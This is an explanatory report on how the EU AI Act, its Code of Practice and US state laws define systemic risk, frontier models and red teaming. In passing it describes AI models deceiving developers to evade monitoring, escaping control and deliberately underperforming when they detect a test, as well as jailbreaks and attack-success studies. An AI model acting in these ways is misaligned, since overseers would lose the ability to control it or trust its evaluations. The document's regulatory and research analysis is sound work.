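Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities are "necessary but not sufficient" for a model to belong to the class, and that it must also pose a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65). Otherwise, a very advanced model with near-perfect safeguards would belong to the class even if it posed no such risk.

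Article 52(2) supports Hacker and colleagues. It allows a provider to argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk although it meets the capability condition, which would be pointless if high capability always meant systemic risk. The Commission accepts that such cases may exist. But under Article 51(1), a model "shall be classified" as having systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions, one of which is high capability. High capability is therefore sufficient for classification until a provider proves an exception. It is not strictly necessary, since the Commission can designate a model for its impact alone. Hacker and colleagues' phrase describes the definition of systemic risk better than it describes the rule for classifying models.

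Their example also fails under the guidelines. The European Commission treats existing or planned safeguards as a way of managing a risk that the model still poses, not as grounds for leaving the model out. This seems right, because people can sometimes remove safeguards, and if safeguards exempted a model, its provider would no longer have a duty to maintain them. But it is then hard to see what the exception covers. The guidelines give no example of a model that has high-impact capabilities and poses no systemic risk.

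### Which risks are "specific" to capable models?

Article 3(65) covers only risks "specific" to high-impact capabilities. If that means kinds of risk that older models do not pose at all, the definition covers very little. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a long list of risks, including false statements, bias, weapons and cyberattacks. Kutterer notes that smaller predecessors had already shown most of these risks. The new danger came from connecting GPT-4 to other systems, which let it find risky substitutes for things its safeguards blocked.

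Hacker and colleagues conclude that "specific" is best understood as a matter of degree. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, so a risk is specific to advanced models if this combination is significantly higher for them. Help with biological weapons can qualify even though older models offer some help too. Hacker and colleagues would have preferred to count any risk from the abilities of the most advanced models, including abilities that ordinary models share, such as writing text. That reading would cover false statements and large-scale discrimination, but they concede that it does not fit Article 51, which links high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and compute.

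If "specific" is a matter of degree, even a severe danger is not systemic when old and new models pose it about equally. Hacker and colleagues give the example of "nudification", in which people use image models far from the frontier to make fake nude pictures of real people. They would define systemic risk separately from deciding which providers to regulate. Legislators could then acknowledge that a less capable model poses a systemic risk and still exempt its provider, for instance because the company is small.

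They also object to the requirement that a risk affect the EU market, since discrimination or damage to democracy may have no clear economic effect. The requirement may come from the Act's legal basis, the EU's power to harmonise its internal market, but the DSA has the same basis and no such condition. They propose reading "market" broadly, as a legal order that includes the protection of fundamental rights.

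### The Code's working list

Providers still needed to know which risks to test for. The Code's chapter on safety and security, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, names four that every signatory with a model in the class must assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which include making it significantly easier for malicious people to develop or obtain such weapons.
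- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated attacks, for example through automated discovery of vulnerabilities.
- Harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

This is closer to "catastrophic risk" in the US state laws than to the Act's own examples. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page has a longer, open-ended list, and the Code's drafters treated its items quite differently:

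| Concern in recital 110 | Place in the Code |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Named risk |
| Problems of control, self-replication | Named risk, under loss of control |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Named risk |
| Disinformation that threatens democratic values | Partly covered by harmful manipulation |
| Bias and discrimination | An example to consider, and a possible source of risk |
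| Harm to privacy | An example to consider |
| Chain reactions | A characteristic that makes a risk more likely to count |

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, using a procedure with three steps:

1. The provider lists risks the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It draws on incidents, knowledge of similar models and information from the AI Office.
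2. It examines the nature and possible sources of each risk, such as the model's abilities, its tendencies and the way people can access it.
3. It decides which of these risks are systemic.

The Code takes the three essential characteristics of systemic risk from Article 3(65) and adds six contributing ones, among them speed, irreversibility and a tendency to set off other risks. The cascade that defined systemic risk in finance therefore counts towards a risk being systemic but is not required. Hacker and colleagues consider the focus on single models a mistake, because research on systemic risk in finance is mainly about interactions. For instance, several institutions might use different models trained on similar data and all make the same error at once, even if none of the models is advanced. Financial regulators also single out individual banks, but largely for their size and connections.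 The Code lists interactions with other AI models as a possible source of risk, but only for models already classed as having systemic risk.

The four named risks also get stricter treatment after this stage. For each one, the provider must define measurable capability levels, including at least one the model has not reached, and describe the protections each level would require. For risks found through the general procedure, the provider can use other criteria if such levels are unsuitable.

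### What happened to fundamental rights

Hacker and colleagues argue that the Code sidelines discrimination, false statements and environmental harm. Fundamental rights are one of the Code's five broad types of risk, but among its four named risks they appear only under harmful manipulation. A provider can therefore conclude that discrimination by its model is not systemic and stop assessing it. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) warns of "risk hacking" when companies choose their own method of measuring risks to fundamental rights. The paper covers the Act's rules for AI systems, but the Code gives model providers similar freedom. The European Commission itself put fundamental rights first when describing systemic risks in its announcement of the July 2025 guidelines.

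The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting did not answer this criticism directly in the statement they published with the Code. They cited difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, and explained that the core of the Act's definition is that a risk must be specific to frontier capabilities. They had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers, and wanted the Commission to state clearly that the duties cover only risks specific to those capabilities. On this view, discrimination, however serious, is not among the named risks because ordinary models discriminate too.

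That is a fair reading of Article 3(65), but it does not fully explain the selection. Older models can also produce disinformation, yet the drafters still named manipulation, presumably because more capable models would be much better at it. The chairs offered no evidence on whether discrimination also gets worse with capability. Recital 110 mentions harmful bias alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

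The difference matters in cases such as Grok's, where the AI model on the social network X produced sexual images of people without their consent on a large scale. The DSA covers this fairly plainly, as illegal content spreading on a very large platform. In the Code, such images are only an example for providers to consider, and since much weaker models can make them, a provider could argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The DSA also matters because, under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a company that builds a model into a very large platform already managing its risks under the DSA is presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues think this presumption can work only if the platform also assesses how its recommendation algorithms amplify what the model produces.

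## Why do three US states define frontier AI in almost the same words?

California, New York and Illinois define frontier AI using a fixed threshold of 10^26 training operations, while the AI Act compares each model with the most advanced ones of its time. The three states' other definitions also match, mostly word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as using "the same core regulatory template". California's legislators wrote most of that template, but the threshold comes from a federal order that no longer applies.

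### A stopgap figure from 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" largely by what it can do. The model must have broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and many possible uses. It must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model that meets these criteria is covered even if it has safeguards.

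The compute figures appear in a later provision on which companies had to report to the government, not in this definition. That provision required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* also presents both categories as interim. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. At that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

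No state kept the lower threshold for biology. That threshold would have covered the large version of ESM3, which was trained with about 1% of the compute a model needs to count as frontier under the state laws. California's legislators listed biological attacks among the dangers of advanced AI, but their law covers such attacks only when a frontier model contributes to them.

The federal order's general figure of 10^26 operations survived in California law. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 of 2024 would have applied to models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A new state board could have updated that scope by regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts, and Wiener then wrote the much narrower SB 53 to carry out their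 recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, eight months after the federal order ended, and so put into statute a number that a cabinet secretary was supposed to keep updating.

### The shared definitions

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Californian text, and these four definitions have the same substance in all three states:

- **Frontier model.** A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
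- **Large frontier developer.** A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.
- **Catastrophic risk.** A foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.
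- **Critical safety incident.** Any of four events: unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; loss of control that causes death or injury; or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Deception counts only outside tests designed to provoke it, and only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

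Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Only large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Revenue determines which developers count as large, so a start-up that spends billions on a frontier model but earns little has only the lighter duties.

The three routes to catastrophe resemble the three examples in the federal order, but the states treat cyberattacks more narrowly. The order covered models that enable people to carry out attacks. The states count a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, a condition they do not apply to help with weapons. If a hacker directs a frontier model through each stage of an attack, the damage does not fall under this route, however large.

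The laws also limit catastrophic risk to harm from a "single incident", which they do not define. A model that helped defraud thousands of people separately might cause more than $1 billion in losses without any one incident reaching the threshold. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model.

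### How New York's own definitions disappeared

New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act, with their own definitions, in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. Counsel Stack reproduces the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December. Like SB 53, that version set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it also required the compute to have cost more than $100 million. It covered smaller models trained with the help of a larger one, a method called knowledge distillation, if the compute for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. A developer counted as large if it had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, whatever its revenue.

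Governor Hochul had negotiated changes with the legislature. Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and she signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment repeals the original article and replaces it with one that uses California's definitions, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that some important provisions of the earlier version survived.

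The new definitions are broader in that they drop the cost condition and lower the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe from at least 100 to more than 50. But they also omit the clause on distilled models and the original, much wider definition of a reportable incident. Under that definition, theft or accidental release of a model's weights counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

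The committee's analysis lists California's requirement of actual injury among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns, along with the increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. New York's lawmakers therefore adopted a text shaped by concessions made in California.

### Where the three laws differ

Illinois followed a few months later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and that its drafters modelled much of it on the other two laws. The text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* departs from them mainly in what developers must do, and hardly at all in what the terms mean:

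| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit of large developers | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state by large developers | Not required | Renewed every two years, with a share of the state's costs | Required from 2027, with a fee |
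| Duty to publish a safety framework begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Outside access that does not count as deployment | Mainly for developing or evaluating the model | Mainly for developing or evaluating the model | Mainly for researching, developing or evaluating the model |

Some small differences in wording could still matter. In California and New York, the definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use", so a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model probably does not qualify. Illinois's shorter version leaves this less clear. The Illinois drafters also took their general definition of AI from an earlier state law on digital imitations of people's voices and likenesses. Adams and colleagues had warned about reusing definitions from laws with different aims, although here the compute threshold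 mostly determines which models are covered.

### Why legislators copy

Copying a definition saves time. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that Illinois's SB 315 sat idle for over a year before the Senate took it up again on 7 May 2026. By the end of that month, the Senate had passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. California's final votes on SB 53 were closer, at 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

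A text that another governor has signed is also politically safer than a new one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding proposals failed while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. Competing bills borrowed from the template too. Fortune (2026) describes another Illinois bill from that spring, SB 3261, which also dealt with harm to children. Its definition of catastrophic risk also referred to a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, and to death or serious injury to 50 or more people.

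The wording had hardly been tested in practice, though. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, less than three months before Hochul signed New York's amendment and less than five before Illinois's senators voted. California's first public summary of incidents and first annual review of the definitions are not due until January 2027. Legislators in New York and Illinois knew the text could pass, but not yet whether it covered the right models or produced useful reports.

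Companies also help keep the wording in place, because each state that adopts it gives them another reason to want the next state to do the same. To comply with California's law, a developer has to decide which of its models exceed 10^26 operations, train staff to recognise the four kinds of incident, and set up a procedure for reporting them. Another state with the same definitions then adds little work, while a state with different ones may require a second set of procedures. Latham & Watkins treat the Illinois law as one more measure to fit into developers' compliance programmes. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says that New York's amendment could ease compliance in several states at once.

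### OpenAI and the template

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its safety practices align with legal requirements, including California's law and the EU Code of Practice. The framework covers the Code's four named risks, including harmful manipulation, which California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. OpenAI could satisfy both sets of rules with one document by covering the longer list of risks. The company still bases its risk management on its older Preparedness Framework, so the legal terms add to its own terms rather than replace them.

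OpenAI also campaigned for the shared template. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sets out the company's idea of "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. Under this idea, states create a de facto national standard by "passing laws that mirror one another". Lehane counts safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits as the essential elements, and warns that further additions could lead to "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress next build a federal law on the three state laws and then override state rules on the same risks.

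Earlier in the spring, the company had backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, which experts told Fortune was a markedly weak approach to liability for catastrophes. Its later support for the template shows that a company with large legal and safety teams can accept these definitions, but is poor evidence that they cover the right risks. Anthropic, another developer covered by the law, had already supported SB 53 in 2025.

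### One standard, and its mistakes

The template gives the country something close to a national standard without an act of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, in effect every major frontier developer in the world. Such a developer can determine once, rather than state by state, whether its model is a frontier model.

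The federal standard differs from the states'. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the 2026 executive order uses the term "covered frontier model" and has officials identify such models through classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A model could therefore be "frontier" under state law but not under the order, or vice versa.

States that use the same wording also share any mistake in it. If a foreign intelligence service steals a frontier model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt, the theft is not a critical safety incident in any of the three states, so the developer has no duty under these laws to report it. New York's original text could have covered the theft. OpenAI's blueprint for Congress lists unauthorised access to sensitive weights as reportable and does not mention injury.

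Three legislatures would have to amend their laws to remove the mistake from the template, and critics would accuse the first to act of creating a patchwork of state laws. In practice, one state may be enough when a definition covers too little. If New York again required reports of stolen model weights, every large developer operating there would have to report them, whatever California's law required.

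A definition that covers too much is harder to correct. If California raised its compute threshold to exempt models that had become ordinary, the same models would remain frontier models in New York and Illinois, and their developers would gain little until those states acted too. Covering too much may become the more common problem. Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California's legislators also worried that the definition might cover too little. They acknowledged in their findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

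## What does the law mean by "red teaming"?

A developer whose model falls under these laws must check it for the risks they name, and red teaming is a common way to do so. AI developers borrowed the term from the armed forces and computer security. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to military war games, in which a red team played the enemy to expose weaknesses in its own side's plans. Security specialists later applied the term to people who attack an organisation's computers as a real intruder would.

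The older kind of red team works with the permission of the organisation it attacks. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, describe it as a group "authorized to emulate an adversary's attack". They note that AI researchers use the term for testing that covers a much broader set of flaws, and that outsiders may do this testing with or without the developer's consent.

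### A broader meaning in the 2023 order

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the broader meaning legal form by defining "AI red-teaming" as structured testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system. These weaknesses include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. Under this definition, testers "most often" use adversarial methods, but they don't have to. If a team gave a chatbot several hundred ordinary job applications to see whether it rates women lower than men, that could count as red teaming under the order, even though nobody imitates an attacker.

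The wording mattered because the order required developers of dual-use foundation models to report the results of their red-team tests to the government. It also directed the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for the tests. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law objected that the order had made red teaming an umbrella term. It now arguably covered penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) and automated scans, each of which has its own method. They warned agencies not to confuse these activities when carrying out the order, and not to neglect other safeguards in favour of red teaming.

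Geiger and Chopra still welcomed tests for discrimination and harmful advice. These tests are worth including because a model can harm people without any attacker, and a team that only imitates attackers could miss such harm. For example, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research in which language models assigned speakers of African-American English lower-prestige jobs and harsher criminal judgements than speakers of Standard American English.

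But using one term for so many activities makes a developer's report hard to interpret. "We red-teamed the model" could mean that specialists attacked it for a month or that a program ran through a list of questions. The order's definition lapsed when the order was revoked in 2025, but people still use the term broadly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) calls this usage "overly broad" and describes how automated methods blur the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking, which scores models on a standard set of tests.

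### The duty in Article 55

The EU AI Act's main testing duty refers to "adversarial testing" rather than "red teaming". *Article 55* requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and mitigate systemic risks. The Act never defines adversarial testing, and Article 55(1)(a) doesn't specify who should do it, for how long, with what access to the model, or what result should worry the provider.

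The stated aim makes the duty narrower than the American definition. Under this article, a provider has to test for discriminatory answers only if discrimination by its model is a systemic risk, which is doubtful when older models discriminate too. The reference to standardised protocols also means little so far because there are no harmonised standards, and most of the detail comes from the Code of Practice.

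### What the Code of Practice adds

The long glossary in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines neither adversarial testing nor red teaming. The chapter lists "red-teaming and other methods of adversarial testing" as one example of how to evaluate a model, alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. On its own, this list would let a signatory leave out adversarial testing, the one method that Article 55 requires.

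An appendix mostly closes the gap by requiring signatories to test whether their safeguards hold "under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and attempts to remove the safeguards through training. A different appendix uses the term in its old security sense, recommending "frequent red-teaming" to check who can get into a company's networks and premises.

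The Code is more precise about the quality of the tests:

| | What signatories must provide | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Technical skill combined with knowledge of the risk, shown for example by a PhD or three years of relevant work | These qualifications are only indicative |
| Access | As appropriate, the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards | Providers weigh access against the security of the model |
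| Time | Enough to design, run and analyse the tests; at least 20 business days suits most of them | Providers can justify a different period |
| Effort | At least the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and the tools it will have in normal use | Providers write the misuse scenarios themselves |
| Outside testers | Independent evaluators, in addition to the provider's own | There are two exceptions |

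A model can appear harmless in a test because the testers prompted it clumsily or lacked the right software, or because it detected the test and deliberately underperformed. The Code's rule on effort therefore requires state-of-the-art methods for bringing out a model's abilities, such as additional training or more computing time.

Outside evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. A provider can do without them if its model is no riskier than a suitable earlier one, or if it finds nobody qualified despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, holds that outsiders bring independence and specialised expertise but cannot replace internal teams, who know their own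 systems well. The Code's drafters seem to have agreed, since they require both.

### Assessments in the state laws

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do not require "red teaming" by name. They refer instead to assessments of catastrophic risk. According to Morrison Foerster, a large developer releasing a new model in Illinois must summarise its assessments, their results and how far third-party evaluators took part. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes similar reports under California's SB 53, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law generally follows the other two.

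These provisions only require developers to disclose any outside evaluation, so a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that. Starting in 2028, Illinois's annual audits will check whether developers follow their safety frameworks, which is a different task from attacking the model.

The three state laws come closest to describing red teaming in an exclusion from their definitions of a critical safety incident. Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538*, like the other two, does not count a model's deception of its developer as an incident if it happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without this exclusion, developers might have to report deception that their own red teams provoked, which would give them a reason to test less. But a developer that discovers deception during ordinary internal use has some incentive to call that use an evaluation, and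 the definition does little to prevent this.

As first enacted, Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI did use the term. It let companies cite "adversarial testing or red teaming" to show compliance, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### What a test can prove

A successful attack proves that a model can fail in that way, while an unsuccessful one proves only that this attack failed. Even under ideal conditions, many unsuccessful attacks leave room for doubt. Suppose that testers could draw 1,000 prompts at random from all those that attackers will ever try, and that none of them worked. If a random prompt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this result is

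(1 − p)^1000

This chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.003. The testers could therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above roughly 3 in 1,000. Attackers who made a million attempts might still succeed almost 3,000 times. Real testers are in a worse position, because attackers invent new methods and repeat the ones that work. The value of a clean result depends on the testers' skill, time and access.

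It also depends on what the testers were looking for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and found that they differed in thirteen respects. Some exercises used crowdworkers and others used licensed professionals. One set of instructions was to "make the AI behave badly", while others named a single risk and divided it into subcategories. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two weeks is about half the period that the Code treats as suitable for most evaluations, although that period includes designing the tests and analysing the results.

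Feffer and colleagues then tested how much the instructions alone could change the results. They took five real sets of instructions, from organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, and made 45 versions that named different harms more or less precisely. An AI model turned each version into 100 attack prompts, which the team used against five models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results, and another AI model judged whether each had succeeded.

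| Instructions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| With examples of harmful behaviour | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With explicit definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

Naming a specific danger in the instructions sometimes made it harder to find. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general, but only 5.3% did when they named a danger such as making the poison ricin. The precise wording seems to have triggered the model's refusals. Overall, changing the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model.

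Two companies could therefore conduct and document adversarial testing of the same model, as Article 55 requires, and report quite different success rates. The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the rest because Feffer and colleagues did not vary these features independently of the five original texts. Also, the attackers were AI models, and people might respond to the instructions differently. The general pattern still held when the team repeated the experiment with a frontier model, first as attacker and then as target.

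Feffer and colleagues conclude that a red-teaming exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". They want companies to disclose, or at least describe, the instructions for these exercises. Under the Code, signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for the AI Office but need only publish a high-level summary.

Practitioners also disagree about what red teaming is. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. Twenty saw red teaming as searching an enormous number of possible prompts for those that make a model fail, and mostly judged it by the share of attacks that succeeded and how widely they had searched. The other two saw it as detecting inappropriate content, and compared the model's answers with labels fixed in advance. Nineteen of the 22 tested only single exchanges, whereas the Code's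 description of harmful manipulation emphasises "multi-turn interactions". Fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the study is a poor guide to how the largest developers do red teaming.

*Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people involved in red teaming in China, more than half of whom had under a year's experience. The researchers excluded two others who red-teamed AI in textile factories, because those two were looking for risks such as substandard cloth.

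Critics were already worried about this flexibility. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) recounts a 2024 warning by Feffer and colleagues that red teaming could become "security theater" that companies invoke whenever people raise concerns about AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field still lacked agreed standards for the scope and structure of the tests. The Code's rules on time, access and effort address part of this criticism but apply only to signatories.

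### Independent testers and the law

Researchers outside the companies also test released models, often uninvited, and the breadth of the term creates a legal problem for them. American law gives some protection to good-faith security research, but much of what people now call AI red teaming is not about security. Someone who tricks a chatbot into revealing another customer's password has found a security flaw, but using the same trick to get racist advice probably doesn't reveal one.

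Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, one of the laws involved, bans people from circumventing technical controls on access to software. Security researchers have an exemption. In 2024 the Copyright Office considered a similar one for research into bias and other flaws in AI, but researchers did not get it. One reason, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, was that the office thought several common techniques do not violate section 1201, including jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban and getting round limits on the number of requests. But a researcher who breaks encryption to study bias probably still violates it.

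The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, leaves a similar gap. Under Department of Justice policy, prosecutors should decline cases against good-faith security researchers. But researchers cannot enforce that policy in court, and it does not clearly cover tests for discrimination or false statements.

Companies can also shut researchers out without going to court. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that companies had suspended the accounts of good-faith researchers without warning or a chance to appeal. They argued that uncertainty about such reprisals gives researchers an incentive to choose less sensitive topics. They proposed that developers promise a two-part "safe harbor" protecting researchers from legal action and account suspension.

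The Code of Practice includes something close to this for systemic risks. After releasing a model, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to it, unless it is no riskier than a suitable earlier model. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately misusing confidential user data. Signatories can normally delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days. But they set the criteria for choosing these evaluators, so a researcher who tests a model uninvited may not benefit.

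### When an authorised test resembles a cyberattack

Security researchers also use AI models to test other people's systems with the owners' permission. Several state laws and bills list cyberattacks among the dangers that developers must reduce, and most do not expressly exclude such tests. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, a review from August 2026, compares their wording:

| Law or bill | What it covers | Are authorised tests excluded? |
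|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4668 and Illinois HB 3506, both still bills | A cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" | No |
| California SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | A cyberattack by a frontier model acting without meaningful human oversight | Only if a person directs the test |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | The same, with "cyberattack" limited to access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" | Yes |

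A scanner built on a frontier model might probe a network for hours without supervision. It could then meet the oversight condition in California, New York and Illinois even if the network's owner had paid for the test.

The practical danger is smaller than the wording suggests, because none of these measures makes researchers liable and they concern only harm on a huge scale. A court might also decide that an authorised test is not an "attack".

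The review's concern is an indirect effect. A developer with a legal duty to reduce cyber risk has one more reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, and a tester's request can look like a criminal's. NIST acknowledged this difficulty in draft guidance of January 2025. Companies were already filtering out such requests before most of these measures existed. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated an intrusion in July 2026, commercial models' safeguards blocked its first attempts at analysis, so its staff switched to an open-weight model on their own computers. The laws may only discourage companies from loosening filters like these, and the review presents even that effect as an inference.

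Connecticut's definition gives a company's lawyers a reason to allow authorised tests, but doesn't require the company to allow them. A model also can't easily verify that a user has permission. NIST's draft suggests giving verified organisations access to sensitive abilities first, which would put independent researchers at a disadvantage. The review proposes adding a sentence to each bill saying that developers need not restrict good-faith security research on systems the user is authorised to test. That would help someone looking for security flaws in a company's network, but not someone testing a chatbot for racial bias.

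## How can a legal definition be changed once it is adopted?

Adding a sentence to a bill is fairly easy while legislators are still debating it, but once they have passed it, the procedure depends on which text contains the wording. According to the European Commission, the AI Act can generally be amended only through the legislative procedure, although the Commission can adapt certain parts itself. The Commission can also revise its guidelines, and the AI Office can revise the Code of Practice. The Court of Justice can disagree with both about what the Act means.

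| Route in the EU | Who acts | What can change | Who can block it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative amendment | The Commission proposes; Parliament and the Council adopt | Anything in the Act | Parliament or the Council | About eight months in 2026, three years for the original Act |
| Delegated act | The Commission | The 10^25 threshold, benchmarks and the criteria in Annex XIII | Parliament or the Council | Normally three to six months after the Commission adopts it, plus drafting |
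| New guidelines | The Commission | Its own reading of the Act, including the 10^23 test | Nobody in advance | Almost three months from the start of the consultation to publication in 2025 |
| New Code of Practice | The AI Office, with the signatories | The named risks and the measures for handling them | Each signatory, for itself | A review at least every two years |
| Court ruling | The EU's judges, once someone brings a case | The binding interpretation | Nobody, but legislators can reword the Act afterwards | Usually more than a year |

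Only a legislative amendment can reword Article 3, which defines general-purpose AI models, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk.

### How the EU amended the Act in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, shows how this procedure works. The Commission wanted to postpone the rules on high-risk AI systems, mainly because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed to comply. The amendment then went through these steps:

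| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its own amendments |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators reach a political agreement |
| 13 May 2026 | The Council undertakes in writing to approve the agreed text |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament votes for it |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council approves it |
| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and the Council sign it |
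| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes it in its Official Journal |

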